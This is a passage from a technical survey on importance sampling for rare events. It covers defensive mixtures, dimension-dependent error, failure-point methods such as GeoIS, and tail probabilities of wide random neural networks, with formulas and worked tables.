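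These tests went up to 20 dimensions, and Gao and Karniadakis acknowledge that the heavy tail stops helping in high dimension. Lorek and colleagues ran a publicly available implementation on the Powell function. It gave a reasonable estimate of $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$ in 4 dimensions, but its estimate in 40 dimensions was $9 \times 10^{-24}$, eighteen orders of magnitude too low.

In both the safe method and the flow mixtures, the broad component serves only to explore and plays no part in the final estimate. The older defensive mixture keeps it there. It samples from

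$$q_\lambda = \lambda \pi + (1-\lambda)\,q,$$

so a fraction $\lambda$ of the draws comes from the original distribution. Since $q_\lambda \geq \lambda\pi$, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. The second moment of the weights is then at most $p/\lambda$, and the method never needs more than about $1/\lambda$ times as many draws as plain Monte Carlo, however bad $q$ is. This holds for any target, including a non-Gaussian posterior, provided one can sample from it and compute its density. When Lorek and colleagues tried it on the two-disc event, a reverse fit with $\lambda = 0.1$ had a relative error of 7.5%, compared with 1.8% under the covariance condition. The error rose to 9.8% at $\lambda = 0.5$.

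Bounding the weights does not ensure that a missed region is sampled within a reasonable number of draws. In the $|Z| > 4$ example, suppose the proposal of mean 4 is given a defensive component with $\lambda = 0.1$. In a run of 450 draws, about 45 come from the original distribution, and the chance that any of them falls below $-4$ is about 0.14%. Almost every run therefore gives an estimate near half the true probability. In the rare run with such a draw, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 350 times the true value. A 95% chance of drawing at least one value below $-4$ would take around 950,000 draws, which is not far from the 1.6 million that plain Monte Carlo needs for 10% relative error.

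Practitioners also monitor the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the weight of draw $i$ if it is a hit and zero otherwise. If all $n$ hits have the same weight, the formula returns $n$, and if one hit dominates it returns about 1. For large $N$ it approaches $N/(1+\chi^2)$, so it restates the relative error as a number of equally weighted hits. A low value is a reliable sign of trouble, but a high value can be misleading. With 450 draws from the normal with mean 4, it comes out at about 82 for the event $Z > 4$. For $|Z| > 4$ it also comes out at about 82, because the sample contains no draws from the other side. With the true divergence of about $10^{15}$ in the formula, the result would be practically zero.

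Adding components or restarting the fit from different points may turn up a region that earlier fits missed. Another check is to lower the threshold until plain draws produce hits, and see whether the proposal covers all of them. This check can miss a region that is negligible at the lower threshold but important at the true one. Plain draws at the true threshold do give a guarantee, because the rule of three also bounds the probability of the part of the event that the proposal doesn't cover. But ruling out a small missed region takes as many draws as ruling out a whole event of the same probability.

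## How error grows with dimension: Gaussian events with one most likely failure point

A proposal can cover the whole event and still fail because the dimension is high, as in the earlier example with a variance of 0.6 in 99 directions. Let the target be a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, and let the proposal have the same mean but variance $s^2$ in every direction instead of 1. The average squared weight is then a product of $d$ equal factors:

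$$\int \frac{\pi(\theta)^2}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta = \left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{2s^2-1}}\right)^d.$$

At $s^2 = 1.1$ each factor is 1.004, but the product is about 63 for $d = 1{,}000$, about $10^{18}$ for $d = 10{,}000$, and about $10^{40}$ for the 22,308 weights of the strain-field network of Cho and colleagues. At $s^2 \leq 1/2$ the product is infinite in any dimension. If the event does not depend on these directions, the integral of $\pi_A^2/q$ grows by this product, and the number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion.

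This happens because nearly all draws from a high-dimensional normal distribution lie in a thin shell. In 10,000 dimensions, draws from the target lie about $100 \pm 0.7$ from the origin and draws from the proposal about $104.9 \pm 0.7$, so the two shells hardly overlap.

If the proposal has the right variance but its mean is off by a vector $\delta$, the average squared weight is $e^{|\delta|^2}$ in any dimension, so a total error of one standard deviation multiplies it by 2.7. If instead the mean is right and the variances are slightly off, the average squared weight is roughly $\exp(\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i e_i^2)$, where $e_i$ is the relative error of the variance in direction $i$. Small errors in many directions can therefore matter more than a large error in one. Doubling a single variance adds 15% to the average squared weight, whereas increasing each of 1,000 variances by 10% multiplies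 it by 63.

A fitted covariance matrix has about $d^2/2$ entries, each with sampling error. When the fit uses $M$ equally weighted draws from the zero-variance proposal, errors in the fitted mean multiply the average squared weight by about $e^{d/M}$, and errors in the covariance multiply it by about $e^{d^2/(2M)}$. For $M = 5{,}000$, the second factor is about 3 at $d = 100$ and more than 50 at $d = 200$. Above about 430 dimensions, the smallest fitted variance typically falls below half its true value, which makes the average squared weight infinite.

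One remedy is to change the distribution in only a few directions and sample all the others from the target. The densities in the unchanged directions cancel in the weight, so those directions add no error, however many there are. In a related result for engineering reliability problems, Au and Beck found in *Important sampling in high dimensions* (2003) that normal proposals centred on likely failure points remain usable in high dimension if their covariance stays close to the target's.

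### How many draws are enough

The average squared weight overstates the difficulty, and the earlier rule of roughly $e^K$ draws is a better guide, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_A$ to $q$. The rule comes from a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, which Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, restate for rare events. With $N = e^{K+2t}$ draws, for any $t > 0$, the average absolute error as a fraction of $p$ is at most

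$$e^{-t/2} + 2\,P_{\pi_A}\!\left(\ln\frac{\pi_A}{q} > K + t\right).$$

With only $e^{K-2t}$ draws, the probability that the estimate reaches even a fraction $\zeta$ of $p$ is at most

$$e^{-t} + \frac{1}{\zeta}\,P_{\pi_A}\!\left(\ln\frac{\pi_A}{q} \leq K - t\right).$$

So a run that is much too short will usually underestimate the probability. Both bounds are useful only if the logarithm of the weight stays close to its mean, $K$.

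In the opening example with $s^2 = 1.1$, $K$ is about $0.0022\,d$, so $e^K$ is 9 at $d = 1{,}000$ and about four billion at $d = 10{,}000$. Four billion is far below $10^{18}$ but still too many samples for most networks. It is also a rough figure, because the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 6 at $d = 10{,}000$, which blurs the threshold by a factor of several hundred. At $s^2 = 1/2$, where the variance is infinite, $e^K$ is about 5 in ten dimensions and $10^{67}$ in 1,000. A proposal with infinite variance can therefore be tolerable in low dimension but useless in high dimension.

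The error depends less on the number of random quantities than on the number of directions in which the proposal and the target differ. *Importance sampling: Intrinsic dimension and computational cost* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea using an effective dimension. For a linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, where the prior is the proposal for the posterior, the effective dimension is the sum, over all directions, of the fraction by which the data reduce the prior variance. A direction that the data do not inform adds nothing, so a model with a million weights can have an effective dimension of ten.

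### The most likely failure point

The best-understood rare events in high dimension are those whose probability concentrates around a single point. Let $\theta$ consist of $d+1$ independent standard normal variables, a form to which any Gaussian can be reduced by a linear change of variables, and let the event be $f(\theta) \geq L$. The density falls with distance from the origin, so the most likely failure point $\theta^*$ is the point of the event closest to the origin. An optimiser can find it by using gradients of $f$ to minimise $|\theta|^2$ subject to $f(\theta) \geq L$. Its squared distance from the origin is $\lambda = |\theta^*|^2$. For the event $Z > 4$, $\theta^*$ is 4 and $\lambda$ is 16.

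The event's boundary touches a flat plane at $\theta^*$. Let $x$ be the $d$ coordinates along this plane, and let $\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top A x$ be the quadratic approximation to the height of the boundary above it. The second-order reliability method, a standard tool in structural engineering, estimates the probability as

$$p_2 = \frac{e^{-\lambda/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\lambda\,\det H}}, \qquad H = I + \sqrt{\lambda}\,A.$$

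For a flat boundary, $H$ is the identity matrix. If the boundary bends away from the origin, the eigenvalues of $H$ exceed 1 and the probability is smaller. The formula needs no sampling, and for $Z > 4$ it gives $3.35 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 6% too high. In a fixed dimension, its relative error shrinks like $1/\lambda$ as the event becomes rarer, but the constant factor in that error can grow quickly with the dimension.

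### Shifting the mean

The simplest proposal built on this point is a normal distribution with mean $\theta^*$ and the target's covariance. For $Z > 4$ it is the normal with mean 4 from the first example. Li and colleagues derived how its error grows as the event becomes rarer in a fixed dimension. With $h_1, \dots, h_d$ for the eigenvalues of $H$, their result is equivalent to

$$\chi^2(\pi_A \,\|\, q) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\sqrt{\lambda}\;\prod_{i=1}^{d} \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{2h_i-1}}.$$

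The factor in front of the product is the $1.25\,t$ found earlier for $Z > t$. The proposal spreads its draws over a depth of about one standard deviation, while the event's probability lies in a layer of depth about $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the fraction of useful draws shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. Li and colleagues measure rarity by the noise variance $\varepsilon$, which is inversely proportional to $\lambda$, so the relative error grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

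Each factor of the product is the opening formula with $h_i$ in place of $s^2$. Along the boundary, the zero-variance proposal has a variance of about $1/h_i$ while the shifted normal keeps a variance of 1, so curvature creates the same variance mismatch as in the opening example. In a wave problem from Li and colleagues, one direction has $h \approx 58$, which alone multiplies the required number of draws by 5.4. Ten directions with $h = 3$ would multiply it by 19.

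The result requires every $h_i$ to exceed one half and $\theta^*$ to be the point of the event closest to $-\theta^*$. The two-sided event $|Z| > 4$ violates the second condition because $-4$ is itself in the event.

### Matching the boundary

Wang and colleagues designed their method, GeoIS, to match the zero-variance proposal both along the boundary and across it. Let $u$ be a point's height above the tangent plane and $y$ its height above the quadratic boundary, so that $u = \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top A x + y$. In these coordinates the target density is exactly

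$$\pi = p_2 \cdot \mathcal{N}(x;\,0,\,H^{-1}) \cdot \sqrt{\lambda}\,e^{-\sqrt{\lambda}\,y} \cdot e^{-u^2/2}.$$

Close to $\theta^*$, the height $u$ is small and the last factor is near 1, so the target inside the event is nearly the product of a Gaussian along the boundary and an exponential distribution across it.

1. Find $\theta^*$, the curvature matrix $H$ and the second-order estimate $p_2$.
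2. Draw $x$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, H^{-1})$ and $Y$ from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$.
3. With probability $w$, place the point at height $Y$ above the quadratic boundary. Otherwise place it $Y$ below.
4. If the point is in the event, give it the weight $e^{-u^2/2}/w$ if it is above the quadratic boundary, or $e^{-u^2/2}\,e^{2\sqrt{\lambda}\,Y}/(1-w)$ if it is below. Otherwise give it zero.
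5. Multiply the average weight by $p_2$.

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of $p/p_2$, so the sampling corrects the second-order formula. Without the mirrored draws in step 3, the estimate would miss the parts of the event where the true boundary lies below its quadratic approximation.

The table below shows the effect of dimension for an event like the first test problem of Wang and colleagues. The event's boundary is exactly quadratic, with curvature $1/2$ in each of $d$ directions, and the failure point is 4 standard deviations from the origin. The $d = 0$ column is for the event $Z > 4$. The last four rows give the calculated number of draws needed for 10% relative error.

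| | $d = 0$ | $d = 10$ | $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | $3 \times 10^{-37}$ |
| Second-order formula divided by true value | 1.06 | 1.8 | $1.5 \times 10^{8}$ |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 3.2 million | 1.3 billion | $3 \times 10^{38}$ |
| Shifted mean | 450 | 24,000 | $5 \times 10^{27}$ |
| GeoIS, half the draws below | 100 | 130 | 4 million |
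| GeoIS, no draws below | 1 | 16 | 2 million |

This case needs no draws below the boundary because the quadratic boundary is exact. In ten directions, GeoIS needs at most a hundredth as many draws as the shifted mean. The probability in the last column, $10^{-37}$, is smaller than anyone needs to estimate, but the column shows that error can grow with dimension even when the proposal has the correct boundary. In 100 directions, the small rises of the boundary add up to a typical height of about 8 above the tangent plane, twice the distance to the failure point. The factor $e^{-u^2/2}$ is then far from 1 and varies widely between draws.

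### The error bound

Wang and colleagues prove a bound for general smooth boundaries. The relative mean-squared error of $N$ draws, on an event of high probability explained below, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{w} - 1 + \frac{\epsilon_+}{w} + \frac{\epsilon_-}{1-w}\right)$$

plus a term that is exponentially small in the typical case. The leading part, $(1/w - 1)/N$, reflects the draws that the method spends below the boundary. It equals $1/N$ for $w = 0.5$ and $1/(9N)$ for $w = 0.9$. The corrections $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ measure how badly the proposal fits above and below the quadratic boundary, and the dominant term in the bound on both is usually

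$$\frac{\tau_3\,d}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of directions along the boundary, and $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is the distance to the failure point in standard deviations. The quantity $\tau_3$ measures how quickly the curvature changes along the boundary. It is the largest third derivative of the boundary at $\theta^*$ over directions $x$ with $x^\top H x = 1$, where lengths are in units of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. It is zero for a quadratic boundary or an ellipsoid, in which case terms of order $d^2/\lambda$ dominate.

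These quantities also control the error of the second-order formula. If they are all small, the formula is accurate and sampling adds little. If they are moderate, the formula can be wrong by a large factor, but GeoIS can correct this with more draws. As the dimension increases, how many draws suffice for a given accuracy depends on $d^2/\lambda$ if the whole event grows in proportion to its distance from the origin, and on the larger quantity $d^2/\sqrt{\lambda}$ if a convex event keeps its size and only moves outward. A fixed number of draws suffices if the relevant quantity stays bounded, but if it grows without limit, the bound guarantees accuracy only with exponentially many draws.

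The restriction to a high-probability event is necessary because the weights below the boundary contain the factor $e^{2\sqrt{\lambda}\,Y}$. Close to $\theta^*$ this factor is harmless because the strip between the true and the quadratic boundary is thin and only points in the strip count. Far along the boundary the strip may be wide, and a rare draw near its bottom could have a very large weight. Wang and colleagues therefore bound the error on the event that every draw satisfies $x^\top H x \leq \lambda\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is a radius that depends on the event's shape. This condition fails with probability at most $N e^{-\lambda\kappa^2/4}$. The theorem does not establish whether the full variance is finite.

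The theorem also assumes $\lambda \geq 2(d+1)$, which is hard to satisfy for networks. An event with a flat boundary and a probability of one in a million has $\lambda \approx 22.6$, so this condition allows at most 11 random inputs. For the 22,308 weights of the strain-field network, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 44,000. With a flat boundary, that means a probability below $10^{-9{,}600}$, so no event of practical interest in such a network meets the condition.

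But the bound is pessimistic. For the ten-direction event in the table, even a sharper version for quadratic boundaries only limits $\epsilon_+$ to about 8, while the true value of $\epsilon_+$ is 0.16. The original bound also multiplies the worst derivative by the full dimension, even if the boundary is nearly flat in most directions.

### Experiments

Wang and colleagues compared GeoIS with the shifted mean and with cross-entropy fitting on four events, repeating each setting 100 times. With half the draws below the boundary, GeoIS's squared relative error was about a tenth of the shifted mean's for a quadratic boundary and for a large loss in a stock portfolio, and about a fifth for the exterior of an ellipsoid. With a tenth of the draws below the boundary, it was about a twentieth for the ellipsoid and a fortieth for the portfolio. GeoIS reduces the number of draws needed for equal accuracy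 by the same factors.

At $w = 0.5$ the measured errors mostly followed the predicted $1/N$, which corresponds to a relative error of 1.4% for 5,000 draws. On the quadratic boundary they rose above this level from about 50 dimensions. Cross-entropy fitting with a full covariance matrix performed poorly below 2,000 draws even with $d = 10$. In high dimension it failed completely and severely underestimated the probability, as expected from the number of covariance entries it has to fit.

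The fourth event concerns diffusion through a material with random permeability. With 150 random inputs and $\lambda = 12.5$, the ratio $d^2/\lambda$ is 1,776, and the theorem's assumptions do not hold. The squared error of GeoIS still fell as $1/N$ at $w = 0.5$, and it was about ten times lower at $w = 0.9$. The probability hardly changes as more inputs are added, so only a few of them matter much. The same method would do much worse if the boundary curved in all 150 input directions.

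For the first three events, the reported errors are computed from the scatter of the sampled weights, which may not include rare large ones. The diffusion errors are more convincing because they come from the spread between independent runs. The comparison leaves out the work of finding $\theta^*$ and $H$. Computing all of $H$ takes $d$ Hessian-vector products, each requiring one more forward and one more backward pass through the model. For a large network, $H$ would also be too big to store.

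### The same proposal with thousands of inputs

Li and colleagues independently developed essentially the same proposal. Their analysis keeps the dimension fixed and lets the noise variance $\varepsilon$ go to zero, while the fraction of draws below the boundary shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The relative error for a fixed number of draws then falls like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which is stronger than bounded relative error. But this result also requires restricting the draws to within a fixed distance of $\theta^*$ along the boundary, and the constants may be large. Their analysis of the Kullback–Leibler divergence needs no such restriction and shows that $e^K$ approaches 1.

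They also improve the shifted mean with a control variate, a second quantity with a known average, estimated from the same draws. The control variate here is a version of the estimate for the quadratic event, and its average follows from the second-order formula. Its error on the draws indicates how far the main estimate is likely to be off, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the main estimate. Li and colleagues prove that the relative error of a truncated version of this estimator stays bounded as the noise vanishes.

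Their main test is the height of a wave driven by random forcing, in a simulation with 1,000 to 4,000 Gaussian inputs. Each cell in the table gives the relative error in percent for 10,000 draws, first with 1,000 inputs and then with 4,000.

| Proposal | $p \approx 10^{-7}$ | $p \approx 3 \times 10^{-154}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 6.5, 6.6 | 14.4, 14.1 |
| Shifted mean with control variate | 4.6, 4.8 | 4.3, 3.5 |
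| Gaussian–exponential | 4.2, 3.5 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| Gaussian–exponential, damped curvature | 2.8, 2.8 | 0.9, 0.8 |

Quadrupling the number of inputs hardly changes any of the errors. The extra inputs come from dividing time into finer steps, so they describe the same forcing in more detail and add few new directions in which the boundary bends. For the shifted mean, the constants stay bounded in any dimension if the sum of $(h_i - 1)^2$ over all directions is finite. This sum acts as an intrinsic dimension. A network's additional weights may not behave like finer time steps, so the result may not carry over to wider networks.

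At a probability of $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$, the shifted-mean proposal was more accurate than the undamped Gaussian–exponential proposal. In the most curved direction, the undamped proposal's standard deviation is 0.13 times the target's. This width fits the event near $\theta^*$, but at larger noise much of the event's probability lies further out, where draws are scarce and have large weights. The damped version reduces the curvature correction as the noise grows, and it did better than both. So for events that are only moderately rare, the local shape at $\theta^*$ is an unreliable guide to how wide the proposal should be.

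### Fitting only a few directions

*Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (Tong and Stadler, 2022) combines the failure point with cross-entropy fitting. The method selects the direction from the origin to $\theta^*$ and the few directions tangent to the boundary in which it curves most. Starting from the shifted mean, it fits the mean and covariance of a normal distribution in these directions only, and samples the other directions from the target. Later rounds reuse earlier draws to refit the proposal and to estimate the probability.

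Their first test uses an event with probability $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$ in 2, 334 and 1,000 dimensions. The error was nearly the same in all three and about a quarter of the error with the shifted mean, so the method needs about a sixteenth as many draws for the same error. The test favours the method because the output is linear except in one direction, so two directions describe the event completely. On the diffusion problem of Wang and colleagues, fits in three or five directions performed about as well as GeoIS with $w = 0.5$.

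A fitted normal still has the wrong shape across the boundary, where the zero-variance proposal is close to exponential. As in the $Z > 4$ example, the best fit for rare events is so narrow that the estimator's variance is infinite. Li and colleagues tested a version of Tong and Stadler's method with eight fitted directions on a problem with 4,000 inputs. The median error over 20 repetitions was steady as the event became rarer, but a few repetitions had much larger errors. They suggest Gaussian–exponential proposals as a better family for cross-entropy fitting.

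We can also learn the few directions when curvature takes too long to compute. Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, train a neural network to approximate a slow model and use the network's low-dimensional internal representation to choose which points to evaluate exactly. Their tests go up to 100 dimensions.

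### What the methods assume

The Gaussian assumption covers any inputs that are a known transformation of Gaussian variables, such as the stock prices in the portfolio example, which are exponentials of Gaussians. It also covers a Gaussian approximation to a Bayesian network's posterior, but the method then estimates the probability under that approximation. The exact posterior usually can't be written as a known transformation of Gaussian variables.

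The boundary must be smooth near $\theta^*$, because GeoIS uses two derivatives and its error bound uses four. The boundary must also bend less sharply towards the origin than the sphere through $\theta^*$. Otherwise, $H$ has an eigenvalue of zero or less and the Gaussian along the boundary does not exist. In the ellipsoid test, GeoIS became less accurate as the boundary approached this limit, even though the event was getting rarer.

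Finally, no other part of the event may lie almost as close to the origin as $\theta^*$. Networks often violate this condition. Swapping hidden units turns one failure point into another that is equally likely under the usual prior, and a piecewise-linear network can have several failure points among its inputs. In the wave problem, Li and colleagues found other local minima by starting the optimiser from different initial guesses. All were farther from the origin than $\theta^*$, so they become irrelevant as the noise vanishes, but they contribute to the probability at larger noise.

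## How width changes the tail: networks with random Gaussian weights

Symmetries like these are easiest to study before training, when every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian prior. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers the reverse case, where a wide network has fixed weights and random inputs.

### The Gaussian-process limit

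If a network has $n$ hidden units, and its output weights are independent with mean zero and variance $1/n$, the output is a sum of $n$ small terms. By the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution as $n$ grows. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) applies the same argument layer by layer to deeper networks. The outputs for several inputs become jointly Gaussian, so the random network approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance function, called the kernel, follows from a recursion over the layers, which Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, write as

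$$K^{(1)}(x,x') = x^\top x', \qquad K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $(z_1, z_2)$ is a Gaussian pair with the covariance of layer $\ell$.

At finite width, the output is exactly Gaussian once the hidden layers are known. The proofs in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues, 2026) start from this property. Given one layer's outputs, the units of the next layer are independent Gaussians whose variance is an average over the units before them. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes all non-Gaussian behaviour at finite width to random fluctuations in this variance, which are of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. *Minimaxity and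 Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) derives such a mixture for deep networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(z,0)$.

Convergence to a Gaussian does not guarantee that the Gaussian gives accurate tail probabilities. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves explicit bounds on the 2-Wasserstein distance between a finite network's output and its Gaussian limit. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving one millionth of a standard Gaussian's probability from the centre to ten standard deviations gives a distribution only about 0.01 away from the original, but it raises the probability of an output above 5 from $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$.

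### An example with an exact answer

Consider a network with a single input equal to 1, $n$ hidden units that pass their input on unchanged, and one output:

$$f = \frac{v \cdot w}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The hidden weights $w$ and the output weights $v$ are all independent standard normals, so the dimension is $2n$. Given $w$, the output is normal with mean zero and variance $\kappa = |w|^2/n$, the hidden-layer scale. Averaging over $w$ gives

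$$P(f > y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{y}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\right)\right],$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Since $n\kappa$ has a chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, this is a one-dimensional integral, and it provides the true values below.

For a fixed threshold, the Gaussian limit is accurate once the network is wide enough. It gives $P(f > 5) = 2.87 \times 10^{-7}$. The true probability is $8.7 \times 10^{-7}$ at width 100, $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ at width 1,000 and $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ at width 10,000. The Gaussian value is therefore too low by 67%, 13% and 1.4%, respectively. In general, the limit is accurate at threshold $y$ and width $n$ when $y^4$ is much smaller than $4n$.

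The picture changes if the threshold grows with the width as $t\sqrt{n}$. There are two ways to reach such an output: $v$ can line up unusually well with $w$, or the hidden weights can be unusually large. For a given $\kappa$, the normal tail falls like $e^{-nt^2/(2\kappa)}$, while the density of $\kappa$ itself falls like $e^{-n(\kappa-1-\ln\kappa)/2}$. For large $n$, the probability comes almost entirely from the $\kappa$ with the smallest total exponent,

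$$I(t) = \min_{\kappa > 0}\left[\frac{t^2}{2\kappa} + \frac{\kappa - 1 - \ln\kappa}{2}\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\kappa^2 - \kappa - t^2 = 0$, so the minimum is at

$$\kappa^* = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4t^2}}{2}.$$

The rate function $I(t)$ is the limit of $-\tfrac{1}{n}\ln P(f > t\sqrt{n})$, so it gives the exponential rate at which the probability falls with $n$. The Gaussian limit keeps $\kappa$ at 1 and so has the larger rate $t^2/2$.

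| | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer scale $\kappa^*$ | 1.21 | 2.56 |
| Rate $I(t)$ | 0.113 | 1.09 |
| Gaussian rate $t^2/2$ | 0.125 | 2 |
| Threshold at $n = 100$ | 5 | 20 |
| True probability at $n = 100$ | $8.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{-50}$ |
| Gaussian limit at $n = 100$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-89}$ |
| $e^{-nI(t)}$ at $n = 100$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-48}$ |

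At $t = 0.5$ the two rates are similar, but the exponent multiplies their difference by the width. The Gaussian limit is too low by a factor of 3 at width 100 and by about 150,000 at width 1,000. The rate function determines only the exponent, so $e^{-nI}$ alone can also be inaccurate. In the last row, at $t = 0.5$ and width 100, it is 14 times too high, which is further off than the Gaussian limit.

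If instead the width stays fixed and the threshold $y$ grows, the tail of $f$ falls roughly like $e^{-\sqrt{n}\,y}$, much more slowly than the Gaussian $e^{-y^2/2}$. At width 4 the integral has a simple closed form, which gives $P(f > 5) = 3e^{-10}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, and $P(f > 10) = 5.5\,e^{-20}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$. The Gaussian probability of exceeding 10 is $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$. A wider network has the same kind of tail, but its tail stays close to the Gaussian until the threshold is comparable to $\sqrt{n}$.

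### A proposal from the rate function

The minimisation also suggests how to sample. The output weights don't need to be sampled, because the event has a known normal probability given $w$. The hidden weights should be drawn larger than under the prior, around the size at which the event is most likely to occur.

1. Calculate $\kappa^*$ from $t$.
2. Draw the $n$ hidden weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\kappa^*$.
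3. Compute $\kappa = |w|^2/n$ and the probability $\bar\Phi(t\sqrt{n/\kappa})$.
4. Multiply this by the importance weight $(\kappa^*)^{n/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-1/\kappa^*)\,|w|^2\right)$, and average over the draws.

The earlier warning about changing the variance in many directions at once applied to directions that the event does not depend on. Here the event itself favours a larger scale in all $n$ directions, so the proposal moves closer to the zero-variance proposal. Apart from slowly varying factors, the logarithm of each term in the average is

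$$-\frac{n}{2}\left[\kappa\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa^*}\right) + \frac{t^2}{\kappa}\right]$$

plus a constant. Its slope at $\kappa = \kappa^*$ is zero, by the same equation that defines $\kappa^*$, so the usual fluctuations of $\kappa$ hardly change the terms. For large $n$ and fixed $t$, the squared relative error of a single draw approaches

$$\frac{2\kappa^*-1}{\sqrt{4\kappa^*-3}} - 1,$$

which is 0.05 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.53 at $t = 2$. The width has dropped out, so the estimator has bounded relative error as the network grows and the event becomes rarer.

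The table compares the calculated number of draws needed for 10% relative error at width 100.

| Method | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 110 million | $1.6 \times 10^{51}$ |
| Mean shifted to one failure point | $10^{57}$ | $10^{274}$ |
| Correlated pairs $(v_i, w_i)$ | 600 | 3,000 |
| Output layer integrated, hidden weights from the prior | 500 | $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Output layer integrated, hidden weights inflated | 5 | 54 |

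At $t = 0.5$, most of the gain comes from integrating out the output layer, which requires no fitting. At $t = 2$, integrating it out is useless without the inflation, because a hidden layer drawn from the prior is almost never large enough.

In a wide network, however, a learned scale is useful only if its relative error is at most around $1/\sqrt{n}$. If a fitting procedure overestimates $\kappa^*$ by 10% at $t = 0.5$, the number of draws rises from 5 to about 40 at width 100, to 2,600 at width 1,000 and to $2 \times 10^{16}$ at width 10,000.

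At width 10,000, an event with $t = 0.5$ has a probability of around $10^{-492}$, so this is less of a problem than it seems. For the fixed threshold of 5, the right inflation is only about $25/n$, which soon becomes negligible as $n$ grows. Drawing the hidden weights from the prior and integrating out the output layer gives 10% relative error with about 490 draws at width 100, 36 at width 1,000 and 3 at width 10,000. For an event of a given small probability, this problem gets easier as width increases.

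### Why one shifted mean fails

The usual approach finds the most likely failure point and centres a normal distribution there. Here, the points of the event closest to the origin have $v = w$ and $|w|^2 = tn$, so they form a sphere. The method of Wang and colleagues assumes a single closest point with the boundary curving away from it, but in this case the boundary does not curve away along the sphere.

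The distance from the origin to the closest failure points is also a misleading guide to the event's probability. At $t = 0.5$ and $n = 100$ this distance is 10, while typical draws from the prior lie at about 14.1 and typical draws from inside the event at about 15.5. Within the event, the density is highest at the closest points, but there is so little volume near them that this region accounts for almost none of the event's probability. The density factor $e^{-|\theta^*|^2/2}$ at these points is $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, far below the true probability of $8.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

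Shifting the mean to one of these points makes matters worse than plain Monte Carlo. As with $|Z| > 4$, about half the draws are hits, but they cover only part of the event, and here that part is tiny. The Kullback–Leibler divergence shows this without any approximation. If $(v, w)$ is in the event, so is $(-v, -w)$, so the zero-variance proposal has mean zero. For a proposal with the prior's covariance and mean $m$, the divergence is then

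$$K = \ln\frac{1}{p} + \frac{|m|^2}{2}.$$

Any shift of the proposal's mean increases $K$. Since importance sampling needs about $e^K$ draws, shifting the mean to a closest failure point takes $e^{50}$ times as many draws as plain Monte Carlo. With enough draws to cover the event evenly, a cross-entropy fit of the mean alone would return the prior.

Fitting the covariance can do much better. The best normal proposal for this event, shown in the third row of the table, has mean zero and draws each pair $(v_i, w_i)$ with variance about $\kappa^*$ and covariance about $t$. By symmetry, only two numbers need fitting, whereas an unrestricted covariance matrix in 200 dimensions has 20,100 free entries.

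Most activation functions act on each unit separately, which removes the full rotation symmetry. But the hidden units remain interchangeable, so a failure point in which all 100 units differ has $100!$, or about $10^{158}$, reorderings. No mixture could have a component for each. The hidden-layer scale avoids this problem because it is the same for every reordering.

### Deeper networks and other activations

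Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, study the rate function for networks of any depth. For a single input it has the same two parts as in the example,

$$I_{\text{out}}(t) = \min_{\kappa}\left[\frac{t^2}{2\kappa} + I_{\text{hid}}(\kappa)\right],$$

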